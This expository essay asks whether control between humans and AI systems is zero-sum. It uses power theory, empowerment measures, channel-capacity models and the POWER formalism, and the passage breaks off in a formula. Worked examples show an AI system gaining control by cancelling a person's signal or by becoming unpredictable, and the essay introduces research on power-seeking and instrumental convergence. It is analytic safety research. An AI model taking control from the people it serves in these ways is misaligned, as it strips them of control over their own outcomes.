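# Whether control between humans and AI systems is zero-sum or positive-sum

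## What it means to add up control

Control is the degree to which an agent's choices determine what happens. An agent can be a person, a company or an AI system, and can control anything from the order of meetings in a calendar to the policy of a state. AI systems now make many choices that people used to make, and some that nobody made before, so it matters whether the control they gain must come from humans. Control is zero-sum if one party's gain always equals the other's loss, so that the total stays fixed, and positive-sum if the total can rise. The terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

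Two people can disagree about whether control is zero-sum in the same AI system because one measures what the human can now get done and the other measures who would win a disagreement. Sociologists and political theorists had the same problem when they argued about power among humans, and most of the distinctions needed for AI systems come from that argument.

### Power to and power over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* says that some theorists define power as getting someone else to do what you want (power over), while others define it more broadly as an ability to act (power to). Someone who learns to swim gains the power to cross a river without gaining power over anyone. A prison guard with a key has power over the prisoner and can decide how much power the prisoner has to go anywhere.

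In *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (2012), the political scientist James Read found both senses of power in Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good, which doesn't require anyone else to lose. In *Elements of Law*, he wrote that one man's power resists another's, so power is only the excess of one over the other. Read takes the second remark to describe people in conflict, where equal powers cancel. On that reading, Hobbes's definition allows power to be zero-sum or positive-sum, depending on the circumstances.

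Even power over someone need not come at that person's expense. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A good teacher does this to students' benefit. Researchers then looked for power mainly where preferences clashed, because a clash with a visible winner is the easiest case to observe. Read argues that this made an open definition zero-sum in practice. He also thinks that whether power is zero-sum matters little to anyone who studies only "power to". The question becomes important when one asks how A's power over B affects B's power to act, which is the form it takes for humans and AI systems.

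Another confusion is between the amount of control someone has and their share of it. Suppose an office settles 100 questions a week, of which a manager decides 60 and a scheduling program decides 40. A year later the office settles 200 a week, and each of them decides 100. The manager decides 40 more questions than before, but her share has fallen from 60 per cent to 50. Because shares always add up to 100 per cent, anyone who measures control in shares will find it zero-sum.

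Shares can still be the right thing to measure. The international relations scholar Robert Gilpin, whom Read quotes, held that one state's gain of power is necessarily another's loss even while both grow richer, because he cared about their relative position. In a war, an auction or an election, what counts is having more than the rival, and a theorem establishes something similar for games whose payoffs sum to a constant. Relative control matters to the extent that the parties want incompatible things. When their aims are compatible, the manager has little reason to mind that her share fell.

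### Whether the total can change

The best-known dispute on this point was between two American sociologists, C. Wright Mills and Talcott Parsons. Mills published *The Power Elite* in 1956. In *C. Wright Mills and the Theorists of Power*, Barratt (2014) describes Mills's main contribution as warning Americans of a new distribution of power under business, political and military elites. Parsons replied in 1957 that Mills had the wrong idea of power altogether, because he treated it purely as a means by which one group gets what it wants by preventing another from getting what it wants. Parsons called this the zero-sum concept, and he seems to have introduced the term to the literature on power.

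Parsons instead compared power to wealth, which people have to produce before they can divide it. When depositors trust a bank, it can lend, and the economy ends up with more credit than it started with. Likewise, when citizens trust a government with new obligations, it can do things that no one could do before. His example was the New Deal. He thought total power could also shrink when people lost trust, and he compared the McCarthyism of the 1950s to a run on the banks. The reference entry *collective and distributive power* keeps the resulting distinction between the distributive aspect, which is power by A over B, and the collective aspect, which is the power of A and B together.

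Read thinks Parsons was right that the total amount of power can vary, but that this doesn't answer Mills's warning, since a small elite can gain power whether the total grows or shrinks. The larger gap in Parsons's account is that he followed power for the system as a whole and never explained how it reaches the people inside it. Read compares him to an economist who can track gross domestic product but says nothing about median household income. Read's most telling case is the sociologist Michael Mann's reconstruction of the first states, around 3000 B.C. Mann used Parsons's idea to describe an enormous creation of collective power, and speculated that most of the people involved lost out because they could no longer leave.

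Mann's case matters more for AI than the dispute itself, because it shows that even if control is not zero-sum, no particular party's share is guaranteed.

Parsons had argued mostly by analogy, whereas Arnold Tannenbaum, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, used surveys. His *Control in Organizations* (1962) defines control as any process in which a person or group intentionally affects what another will do, and distinguishes it from authority, the right to exercise control. Economists have since drawn a similar distinction between formal and real authority. Tannenbaum observed that many administrators assume giving workers more say leaves managers with less. He and his colleagues tested this by asking employees to rate, on a five-point scale, how much influence each level of their organisation had, and comparing the answers across workplaces.

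Thirty-one departments of one service company did essentially the same work. Employees in the most productive third rated the influence of the men, the supervisors and the department manager all higher than employees in the least productive third did. Forty insurance agencies showed the same pattern. In more than a hundred local Leagues of Women Voters, members of effective leagues had more control than members of ineffective ones, and the leaders of effective leagues did not have less. *Control, performance, and satisfaction*, a study of 656 salesmen in 36 branch offices, also found that both the manager and the salesmen had high control in the most effective offices.

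One of Tannenbaum's comparisons uses Floyd Mann and Richard Hoffman's survey of an older power plant and a new, highly automated one. The men in the new plant rated their own say at 3.12, against 2.64 in the old, and their foremen's at 3.51, against 2.42. The front office's say was rated at 4.48 in the new plant and 4.56 in the old, a difference that Tannenbaum does not mark as significant. The ratings add up to 9.62 in the old plant and 11.11 in the new, though the sum is crude because the questions differed slightly from level to level. The front office's share of the total falls from 47 per cent to 40 although its say hardly changed, so looking only at shares would exaggerate its loss. Fewer people ran the new plant, and the sum leaves out those without a job there, because nobody asked them how much say they had.

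A five-point scale doesn't force workers' and managers' ratings of influence to sum to a constant, but the ratings could still have moved in opposite directions, and mostly they did not. The ratings are also perceptions, and people in an office that works well may credit everyone in it with influence. The link to performance is looser than the first examples suggest. Thirty car dealerships showed no relation between total control and effectiveness. In an experiment with clerical workers, productivity rose both where the company gave clerks more control and in a comparison group where it gave them less. The surveys make it hard to believe that the total amount of influence at work is fixed, but they don't establish that increasing it makes the organisation better, or that an AI system would increase it as a good foreman does.

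### Gains and losses from a baseline

Control is easiest to add up as changes. H is the change in the human's control and A is the change in the AI system's, both measured from the same starting point. Control is zero-sum when H + A = 0 and positive-sum when H + A > 0. Mutual gain is the narrower case in which H and A are both positive. The sum can also be negative, as in Parsons's run on the bank, when two parties obstruct each other until neither can do much.

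A positive sum does not determine whether H is positive or negative. If an AI system gains five units of control and the human loses two, the total rises by three even though the human is worse off. This is the case that someone who takes "positive-sum" to mean good news is most likely to miss. A system that did not exist last year starts from zero, so any control it has now counts as a gain, and the total will rise unless people have lost at least as much.

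Whether someone has gained or lost control can depend on the starting point, so it needs to be stated. Suppose a driver knows 4 ways to work, a navigation app finds her 16, and a later version shows only 8. She has more control than she had without the app, but less than she had with the earlier version. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an AI assistant that helps a user on a grid of squares where a second person, the bystander, is also trying to move around. It defines the bystander's loss as the control she would have had under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus the control she has under the trained one. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant left the bystander with less control than the reference assistant did in between 27 and 96 per cent of the grids.

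Those grids are toy worlds, and the simulated people in them never adapt to what the assistant does. But they show that the user can gain control while a bystander loses it. Adding up control for "humans" and "AI systems" hides this conflict unless the sum lists the user and the bystander separately.

### Control and welfare

More control can leave people better off in some ways and worse off in others. In the clerical experiment, about 200 clerks gained the right to decide on work assignments, holiday schedules, the length of recess and overtime. They became more satisfied with the company and their supervisors, but less satisfied with their own level in the company and with what they had accomplished by the end of the day. Tannenbaum supposed that responsibility had given them standards that were harder to meet. Workers in the automated power plant, who had more say than their counterparts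 in the old one, more often reported that the work made them jumpy.

People can also have welfare without control. A slaveholder may feed his slaves well, and a victor may offer generous terms. As Read points out, benefits that come entirely through someone else's act do not show that the recipient has much power. An AI system that supplied everything people asked for, but could stop whenever it chose, would give them welfare without control.

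Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, quantify that sort of exposure. They define one agent's power over another as the amount by which it could cut the other's reward by doing the worst thing it could for a single step. In their example game, a player who makes the trusting move earns 3 if her partner cooperates and 0 if the partner turns hostile, so the partner's power over her is 3. The guarded move earns her 2 whatever the partner does, so the partner's power over her is 0. If she subtracts a fraction of the partner's power from her reward, the guarded move becomes better once the fraction passes one third, because at one third the trusting move is also worth 2 (3 − 3 × ⅓). Their assembly line has the same structure at a larger scale. The agents produce more together than they would alone, but any one of them can halt the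 whole line, so working together raises both their rewards and their power over one another.

### Measuring control

The simplest measure of an agent's control is the number of different outcomes it can bring about. Counting actions instead would be misleading, because several actions may lead to the same outcome, as when ten buttons in a lift all go to the same floor.

Counting outcomes ignores who brings them about. If someone disconnects a dial with four temperature settings, but the building's computer keeps moving the room among the same four temperatures, all four still occur even though turning the dial no longer has any effect. Yang and colleagues make this objection to measures based on which states remain accessible, and use a measure called empowerment instead.

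Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv borrowed this idea from information theory in *Empowerment* (2005). They treat an agent's actions as a message sent and the agent's later observations as the message received. An action made a difference if an observer could work out from the result which action the agent took, and it made none if the result would look the same whatever the agent did.

The unit is the bit, the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of 4 equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, one of 16 takes 4, and in general one of n takes log₂ n. Mutual information is the number of bits that the result carries, on average, about the action:

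I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action a, p(s|a) is how likely result s is after that action, p(s) is how likely s is overall, and the sum runs over all pairs of action and result. The figure depends on habit. A person who always presses the left of two buttons transmits nothing, since nobody learns anything from a result that was certain anyway. Channel capacity removes the habit by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could give, and empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later observes. Two buttons that reliably switch a lamp on and off give 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite of what the button says one time in ten, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, to zero. (Yang and colleagues use the mutual information under the agents' actual behaviour,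 without taking the maximum, so their figures depend on habits.)

An agent's empowerment also depends on what it can observe. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one outcome if the person observes only the page, but as two if she also feels her hands. Klyubin and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that doesn't require a view from outside the agent. This is a little awkward when applied to humans and AI systems, because a person who cannot see what her instructions did has less empowerment than a bystander with better instruments would attribute to her.

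Neither a count of outcomes nor a number of bits measures what the outcomes are worth. POWER, written in capitals to mark it as a formal measure, is an agent's average ability to achieve goals drawn from a stated range of possible goals. The result depends heavily on that range. Suppose there are 16 possible outcomes and each goal is a wish for one of them, all equally likely. A person who can reach 4 outcomes gets her wish a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that a goal gives every outcome a random score between 0 and 1, and she takes the best she can reach. With n outcomes to choose from, the best score averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.80 for 4 outcomes.

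One machine could raise the number of outcomes this person can bring about from 4 to 16, and another could reduce it to 2.

| Measure of the person's control | At the start | Machine that opens up outcomes | Machine that closes them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable outcomes | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Empowerment, if her actions work reliably | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER, if each goal is one exact outcome | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
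| POWER, if goals score every outcome | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The measures differ a good deal in size but not in direction. For someone with exact wishes, the gain from the helpful machine is far larger than the loss from the harmful one. For someone who can settle for the best available outcome, the gain from going from 4 outcomes to 16 (0.14) is nearly equal to the loss from going from 4 to 2 (0.13).

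A machine can also reduce the person's control without removing any outcome. Suppose her four buttons form two pairs, and the machine picks at random between the two outcomes of whichever pair she presses. All four outcomes can still occur, but her choice settles only the pair, which is 1 bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) models several agents in one world this way. Each agent's actions reach the others as interference, which reduces their control over their own futures.

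The count so far excludes the machine's own control. Suppose there are 16 outcomes, and she settles part of the result while the machine independently settles the rest, so their bits add up. She starts with 2 bits and the machine with none.

| Who settles what | Person | Machine | Total | Against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the exact outcome and the machine carries it out | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | Positive-sum, all of it hers |
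| She picks one of 8 pairs, the machine picks within it | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits | Mutual gain |
| She picks one of 4 groups, the machine picks within it | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | Positive-sum, hers unchanged |
| She picks one of 2 halves, the machine picks within it | 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 bits | Positive-sum, hers halved |
| Only the old 4 outcomes exist; she picks the pair, the machine picks within it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | Zero-sum |

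The total is 4 bits in each of the first four rows, and her part runs from all of it down to a quarter.

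## When a human and an AI system act on the same output

When a person and a machine each determine a separate part of a result, their bits of control add up. But often they both act on the same part, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system turn the same steering wheel, or an editor and a writing assistant change the same paragraph. Their actions then produce a single result, so what each controls depends on how the actions combine and how much information each has about the other's action.

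Communications engineers already had a model for this situation, the multiple-access channel, in which two or more senders act on one shared output. For example, several ground stations may transmit to one satellite at the same time. *Multiple User Information Theory* (El Gamal and Cover, 1980) reported that the theory of this channel was complete. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) applied the model to agents that share a world and asked what coordination adds to their control.

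### Two actions and one result

In the simplest version, A is one agent's action, B is the other's, and R is the state of the world that follows. A table of probabilities, p(r|a,b), gives the chance of each result r for each pair of actions a and b. An agent can later observe the effect of its action only through R, which is why Capdepuy and colleagues call the environment a choke point. The same table fits a single agent with two hands, except that a single agent can easily coordinate them.

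The model has two capacities:

Total capacity = the largest I(A,B; R) when the agents choose independently, so that p(a,b) = p(a)p(b)

Joint capacity = the largest I(A,B; R) under any p(a,b), coordinated or not

I(A,B; R) is the information that the result carries about the pair of actions. Joint capacity allows for independent choice as well as coordination, so total capacity never exceeds it. When joint capacity is larger, the two agents can control more by coordinating than by acting separately.

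Both figures belong to the pair. Three inequalities determine how the agents can divide the control between them:

A's rate ≤ I(A; R | B)

B's rate ≤ I(B; R | A)

A's rate + B's rate ≤ I(A,B; R)

I(A; R | B) is how much someone who already knows B's action can learn about A's action from the result. The pairs of rates that satisfy all three inequalities form the capacity region. This region is typically a rectangle with one corner cut off when plotted with one agent's rate on each axis.

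Control is zero-sum when the two agents' rates already add up to everything the output can carry. TU Berlin's *Multiple Access Channel Capacity* says that a user can raise its rate only at the expense of others, which is right at that limit. But two agents may start well below it, because they act clumsily or because one of them has not been acting at all, and then both can gain until they reach it. Control over a shared output can therefore be positive-sum when an AI system first arrives and zero-sum later, even if the output itself does not change.

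### Separate, contested and coordinated control

Capdepuy and colleagues classify channels by how coordination affects the agents. In a non-interfering channel, each agent acts on its own part of the result, like two people who each control a lamp. Each person has 1 bit of control whatever the other does, so the pair has 2 bits and the region includes the corner where both have full control. Coordination can only reduce control here. If one person copies the other, both lamps show the same choice and the pair has only 1 bit. Capdepuy (2010) found in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* that each bit of coordination in this channel reduces control by exactly one bit.

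The standard example of a weakly interfering channel is XOR, which describes a staircase light with a switch at each end. The lamp is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same one. Because the lamp has only two states, the two people at the switches control at most 1 bit between them, whether or not they coordinate. Either person can control the whole bit if the other leaves their switch alone, and any control one gains, the other loses. Coordination lets them share the bit. If they use a clock to take turns, each controls the lamp half the time and averages half a bit.

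In a strongly interfering channel, the agents cannot reach the maximum without coordinating. Suppose two people each press 0 or 1. If they agree, the result is what they pressed, and if they disagree, a coin toss decides. If they press independently at random, they disagree half the time, so half of the 1 bit in the result comes from the coin and they control the other 0.5 bits. If they always agree, they control the full bit. Among the channels with two actions per agent and four possible results that Capdepuy and colleagues sampled, coordination never more than doubled the agents' control. They conjecture that it never can, but have not proved it.

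Their erasure channel gives one result for two zeros, another for two ones, and an error symbol for any mismatch, which doesn't reveal which agent chose which. If each agent independently chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the error comes up half the time and the other results a quarter of the time each, so the output carries ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. Three results can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and only if each occurs a third of the time. The agents can reach that maximum only by coordinating, so that they match two times in three instead of half the time.

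The gain of 0.085 bits is tiny, but it is larger than the coordination that produces it. When the agents match two times in three, one agent's action carries only about 0.082 bits about the other's. Capdepuy and colleagues had expected coordination to limit the gain, as it did in most of their channels, and could only guess that the shared information somehow counts twice. Later work on communication networks found much larger effects. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) constructs channels in which the gain grows faster than any polynomial function of the rate at which the senders share information. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (2016) identifies a family of channels in which the gain rises infinitely steeply as cooperation begins, so the first bit of cooperation adds the most. These theorems cover particular channels, and nobody has shown that a shared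 steering wheel is one of them. Still, they rule out the assumption that a person and a machine must exchange a lot of information before coordination helps.

The gain from coordinating may not belong to the agents who coordinate. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that when agents coordinate by following a common signal, subtracting the information that came from the signal brings the pair's capacity back down to the total capacity. The agents have put no more of their own choices into the result than they could have without coordinating. When one person coordinates her own two hands, there is nothing to subtract, because the signal is hers. By the same reasoning, when a person and an AI system control more by coordinating, the extra control is hers to the extent that she is the source of the signal they both follow.

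### Two agents on a strip of squares

Capdepuy and colleagues also placed two agents on a one-dimensional strip, where they move at the same time and cannot occupy the same square. If one agent tries to enter a square that the other is not leaving, it stays where it is. If both try to enter the same empty square, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting it. The researchers compared agents that could only move left or right with agents that could also stay still.

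| Start | Left or right only: total and joint | With "stay": total | With "stay": joint | Class with "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2 bits | 2.5 bits | 2.58 bits | Strongly interfering |
| One empty square between | 2 bits | 2.92 bits | 3 bits | Strongly interfering |
| Two empty squares between | 2 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | Non-interfering |

With only two actions, all three starts are non-interfering, even when the agents stand side by side and can bump into each other. Each of the four pairs of moves, including any that cause a collision, leads to a different arrangement, so an observer who sees the strip afterwards can work out what both agents did. Interference in the model means lost information, which physical obstruction doesn't always cause.

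Adding "stay" gives neighbouring agents nine pairs of actions but only six arrangements. Four of the pairs, such as both staying or both pushing inwards, change nothing. Coordinated agents can choose those pairs less often and reach all six arrangements equally often, which gives log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

Neither neighbour loses by the change. The agent on the left can always step away to the left, and nothing else puts it on that square, so it keeps at least the 1 bit it had before. It can reach three distinguishable squares, worth 1.58 bits, if its neighbour moves away, but only two if the neighbour stays or pushes inwards. Before the change, neither agent had any reason to care what the other did. Now each may gain from the extra action, depending on the other's behaviour.

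### A person and an AI system at the same switch

None of these channels is specific to humans or AI systems, so the example with a person at one switch and an AI system at the other is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on what the person knows.

In the staircase light example, if the AI system sets its switch by a fair coin toss that the person cannot see, the lamp is on half the time whichever way she sets hers. The result has 1 bit of uncertainty both before and after her action is known, so her control is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If she can see the AI's switch before she acts, she can choose whether the lamp is on, even though the AI system behaves the same way as before. No uncertainty remains once she has chosen, so her control is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

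Most machines fall between a coin toss and a fixed habit. If the AI system turns its switch up with probability p, unseen, the formula in *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory* (2010) gives the person 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the uncertainty of a coin with that bias. At p = 0.1 she has 0.53 bits, the same as with a lamp that disobeys one time in ten, and at p = 0.25 she has 0.19. The other h(p) bits go to the AI system, because the pair's information splits into what the result reveals about her action alone and what it reveals about the AI's once hers is known:

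I(A,B; R) = I(B; R) + I(A; R | B) = [1 − h(p)] + h(p) = 1

with B as her action and A as the AI's. Here control is exactly zero-sum, and the AI system gains it by becoming less predictable. (An AI system that tosses coins isn't steering towards anything, of course. It has control only in the sense that its choices make a difference.)

I(B; R | A) is 1 bit even if she learns the position of the AI's switch only after the lamp has gone on or off. By then she can work out what her own action did, but she can't use that knowledge to get light. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines a human's empowerment with the robot's simultaneous action averaged out, which corresponds to the unseen switch and gives 0 bits. That seems the better default for a person who has to act without knowing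 what the machine is doing.

Even then, bits of influence may not get her what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine an interface rewired so that every goal a person pursues leads to the wrong outcome. Her behaviour still reveals exactly which goal she had, so no information is lost, but she has no chance of attaining any goal. A user who learned the new wiring could correct for it, but one who kept trusting the labels would fail every time, even though an observer who counted bits would conclude that she was fully in control.

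Suppose a person and an AI system must each approve or reject a request, and a coin toss decides when they disagree. This coin-toss channel shows the difference between an AI system that is merely predictable and one that cooperates.

| What the AI system does | Person's control |
|---|---|
| Makes the same choice as she does | 1 bit |
| Always approves | 0.32 bits |
| Chooses at random, unseen | 0.19 bits |
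| Makes the opposite choice | 0 bits |

If the AI system copies her, the result is her choice. If it always approves, her approval is decisive but her rejection only leads to a coin toss, so she has at most log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.32 bits of control, which she reaches by rejecting two requests in five. If it chooses at random, the result agrees with her three times in four, and her control is 1 − h(¼) ≈ 0.19 bits. If it always opposes her, the coin decides every request. The AI system gains no control either, because its vote only cancels hers, so the pair's control is zero.

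### When one party pushes much harder

Switches give both parties the same strength. For unequal parties, engineers use the Gaussian channel, in which the result is a number: the sum of the person's input, the AI system's input and some random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The strength of an input is its average squared size. (Engineers call this its power, which has nothing to do with POWER.) For one sender of strength P against noise of strength N, El Gamal and Cover give the capacity as

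C = ½ log₂ (1 + P/N)

Suppose the noise and the person each have strength 1 and the AI system has strength 100, so the AI system's typical push is ten times as large as the person's.

If nobody can see the AI's input, it adds to the noise for her. The total noise is then 1 + 100 = 101, and she has ½ log₂ (1 + 1/101) ≈ 0.007 bits. If the AI's input is known, the observer can subtract it from the result, leaving only the original noise, and she has ½ log₂ (1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. If the AI system relays her signal in phase, pushing in the same direction as she does at the same moment, the sizes of the two inputs add before they are squared. El Gamal and Cover give the combined strength as (√P₁ + √P₂)², which here is (1 + 10)² = 121. She then has ½ log₂ (1 + 121) ≈ 3.47 bits, nearly 500 times what she had when the AI's input was unseen.

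The same formula applies to the AI system, which has ½ log₂ (1 + 100) ≈ 3.33 bits if the person's input is known and ½ log₂ (1 + 100/2) ≈ 2.84 bits if her input counts as noise.

| Situation | Person | AI system | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input is known | 0.007 bits | 2.84 bits | 3.34 bits |
| The AI's input is known | 0.50 bits | 2.84 bits | 3.34 bits |
| The person's input is known | 0.007 bits | 3.33 bits | 3.34 bits |
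| The AI relays her signal | 3.47 bits | 0 bits | 3.47 bits |
| The AI cancels her signal and sends its own | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

In the top row, the two parts add up to about half a bit less than what the pair controls. The missing half bit is information that the result carries about the two actions together but about neither alone, which Capdepuy calls synergy. When one party's action is known, the other party gets this half bit. Between the second row and the third, the person gains exactly what the AI system loses, as must happen along the edge of the capacity region.

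The total is never below 3.32 bits or above 3.47, while the person's part ranges from nothing to everything.

The bottom two rows require the same knowledge. An AI system that knows her signal well enough to amplify it can also subtract it. Cancelling her signal takes only 1 of the system's 100 units of strength, and leaves it with more control (3.32 bits) than if it had left her input in as noise (2.84 bits). Whether it amplifies or cancels her signal depends on its goals, which the model leaves out.

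Relaying also has a bottleneck that the figure of 3.47 leaves out, because that figure is calculated as if the AI system already had her signal. In El Gamal and Cover's relay channel, the relay has to learn the message from the sender, so a strong relay can raise the rate only to the capacity of the link between them. If the AI system receives her instructions through noise as strong as the instructions themselves, she gets at most ½ log₂ (1 + 1) = 0.5 bits, however much power it uses. At that point she would benefit from a better way of telling the machine what she wants, but not from a more powerful machine.

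The AI can make its input known by announcing it or by sending a signal simple enough for the observer to decode first and subtract. The need for a simpler signal is why the AI's part in the second row is 2.84 bits and not 3.33. The human can also get her half bit if she alone knows the AI's entire signal in advance and shapes her own input around it. Engineers call this dirty-paper coding, by analogy with writing legibly on a stained sheet by working the stains into the letters.

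Each additional sender increases total control but reduces the others' equal shares, so the gap between the total and an individual share widens further. El Gamal and Cover compare the channel to a cocktail party at which one listener tries to follow everybody. With m speakers of equal strength, the total is ½ log₂ (1 + mP/N), which grows without limit as m increases. When P = N = 1, the total is 0.5 bits for one speaker, 1.73 for ten and 3.33 for a hundred. Divided equally, that is 0.17 bits each for ten speakers and 0.03 for a hundred.

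### When today's action changes tomorrow's control

Capdepuy and colleagues study a greatly simplified case. They consider one step from a fixed starting state, the environment has no memory, and both agents see the whole result. They say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to more realistic cases. The missing memory is probably the most serious omission for people who work with AI systems, because a party that gains control can often use it to keep control later.

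Capdepuy's thesis adds memory in two small worlds, each with two states and two agents that have two actions each, though he still measures each agent's control one step ahead. In the competitive world, each agent largely controls what happens next in one state and has almost no control in the other, so each tries to keep the world in the state that favours it. He found a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own, that gives each agent about 0.06 bits. Other strategies would have given each about 0.15 bits.

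The probabilities explain the shortfall. In the state that favours the first agent, its choice moves the chance of staying there between 20 and 80 per cent if the second agent holds back, which is worth 0.28 bits. If the second agent pushes for the state that favours it, the range shrinks to between 30 and 70 per cent, which is worth 0.12 bits. The second agent pushes in order to leave the first agent's state, and the first does the same when their positions are reversed. Each spends half its time in its favourable state, so their averages fall by more than half.

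Capdepuy calls this close to a zero-sum game because each agent tries to bring about a state that is bad for the other. But the outcome is worse than zero-sum, since both agents end up with less than half the control they could have had, and mutual restraint would have given both more.

In the collaborative world, one state gives both agents a lot of control and the other gives both very little. The best of the four equilibria gives each agent 0.50 bits, the maximum possible in that world, but the worst gives each only 0.16. The agents' shared interests make the good outcome stable but don't guarantee that they will reach it.

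The problem is worse in his third example, where two climbers have more control the higher they are, because from the top they can get down to any level. A climber trying to move up succeeds one time in ten alone and seven times in ten with help from a partner just above. When the search improved each climber's strategy in turn to increase that climber's own control, it cycled among solutions such as 0.66 or 1.10 bits each. When it improved both strategies together to increase their combined control, it usually reached 1.55. Capdepuy suspects that agents who look only one step ahead cannot see why they should stop to help. Search methods can also get stuck, so the result doesn't prove that self-interest was the obstacle.

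### When each party has its own outcome

A person and an AI system often care about different but connected things. For example, a cyclist and a self-driving car share a road, but the cyclist mainly wants to control where the bicycle goes. The interference channel fits this case better because it has a separate receiver for each sender. Shah and colleagues use it in their model, where each agent treats the others' interference as noise.

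Each agent in the model has a limited budget of effort, which it spreads over the actions that most affect its own future, given the noise from the other agents. Its choice changes the noise for the others, which adjust in turn, and the calculation repeats until no agent gains by adjusting again. An egoistic agent then moves towards states in which its own empowerment is higher, while an altruistic agent moves towards states in which a chosen partner's empowerment is higher.

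Their smallest example has two pendulums, each driven by a motor at its own hinge, with an elastic tendon joining the tips. Each agent observes only its own angle. When both were egoistic and one motor was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When the motors were of similar strength, both agents could get upright together and have high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had. With a torque below about 0.5, neither agent got upright.

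Neither agent had to care about the other to cooperate. They cooperated because neither was strong enough to hold the other down, which is little comfort to a person facing a machine that keeps getting stronger. When the right-hand agent instead worked to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment, as some designers train AI assistants to do for their users, the left-hand agent got upright over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not have done so alone. Extra strength had earlier let one agent dominate the other, but here making the helper stronger widened that range further.

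The model probably overstates how much harm a strong neighbour must do, because it treats the other agents' actions as noise. El Gamal and Cover report Aydano Carleial's result that very strong interference can be harmless, because a receiver can decode the interfering signal and subtract it. If two senders have the same strength as the noise, this works once each one's signal reaches the other's receiver with more than twice the strength of the intended signal. Interference that is too weak to decode but too strong to ignore does more damage. The result requires the interfering signal to follow a code that the receiver knows, so it applies to a powerful AI system only if people can understand what it does.

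The pendulum's empowerment figures describe what an agent could have influenced from where it was, and are a weaker guide to what it controlled through the moves it made. This is because the usual method, as Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, estimates empowerment by imagining small actions applied to a system that is otherwise left alone, then picks the real actions by another rule.

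Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. With only this tendency, the flock soon flew in one direction. Average empowerment fell steadily as the agents aligned, because each lost the ability to choose its own heading. When every agent steered to raise its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher, and the flock settled into two streams going opposite ways.

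Self-interest preserved individual control in that flock, but it doesn't in every crowd. Capdepuy simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, each moving to wherever its own empowerment looked highest. They ended up with 0.53 to 0.60 bits each, little more than the 0.40 they had without any organisation and far less than the 1.38 achieved by behaviour selected for the good of the whole group. The agents crowded together and blocked one another. The flock's agents could pass through a crowd and only needed to control their heading, whereas the agents on the grid needed empty squares.

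In another run, Shah and colleagues had an altruistic flock of 100 raise the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew against the rest of the flock. The other 99 members lost control as a result, because they lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

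## Goal agreement and the contest for control

An AI system that can read a person's signal can amplify it or cancel it, and the channel models do not predict which it will do. That depends on goal agreement, which is how closely the person's and the system's rankings of outcomes match. If the two want the same things, the person may gain from everything the system can do, but if they want opposite things, anything the system gains reduces what she could have had. Most cases fall in between, so it matters how much agreement she needs and whether contracts could make up for a lack of it.

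Bits of empowerment are no help here, because they count influence whatever its purpose. POWER is more useful because its definition starts from goals.

### POWER with more than one player

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, introduced POWER for a single agent and used it to study instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources, because those means serve many goals. POWER is harder to define when there is a second agent, because what the first can achieve depends on what the second does.

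Turner first thought of power among several agents as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, but he made little progress that way. He came up with a better definition while mentoring Jacob Stavrianos, who formulated a theorem about it. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) defines a player's POWER by how well she could do if everyone else carried on as they are. Someone on a team project has the most POWER when her colleagues do whatever she asks, and the least when they sabotage the project. Usually they have aims of their own, and her POWER is somewhere in between.

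The formal setting is a Bayesian game. Chance deals each player a goal, the players choose their actions independently, and each receives a reward that depends on its own goal and on everyone's actions. A strategy specifies what a player does for each goal it might have. Player i's POWER is

POWER(i, σ) = E_t [ max_a f_i(t, a, σ₋ᵢ) ]

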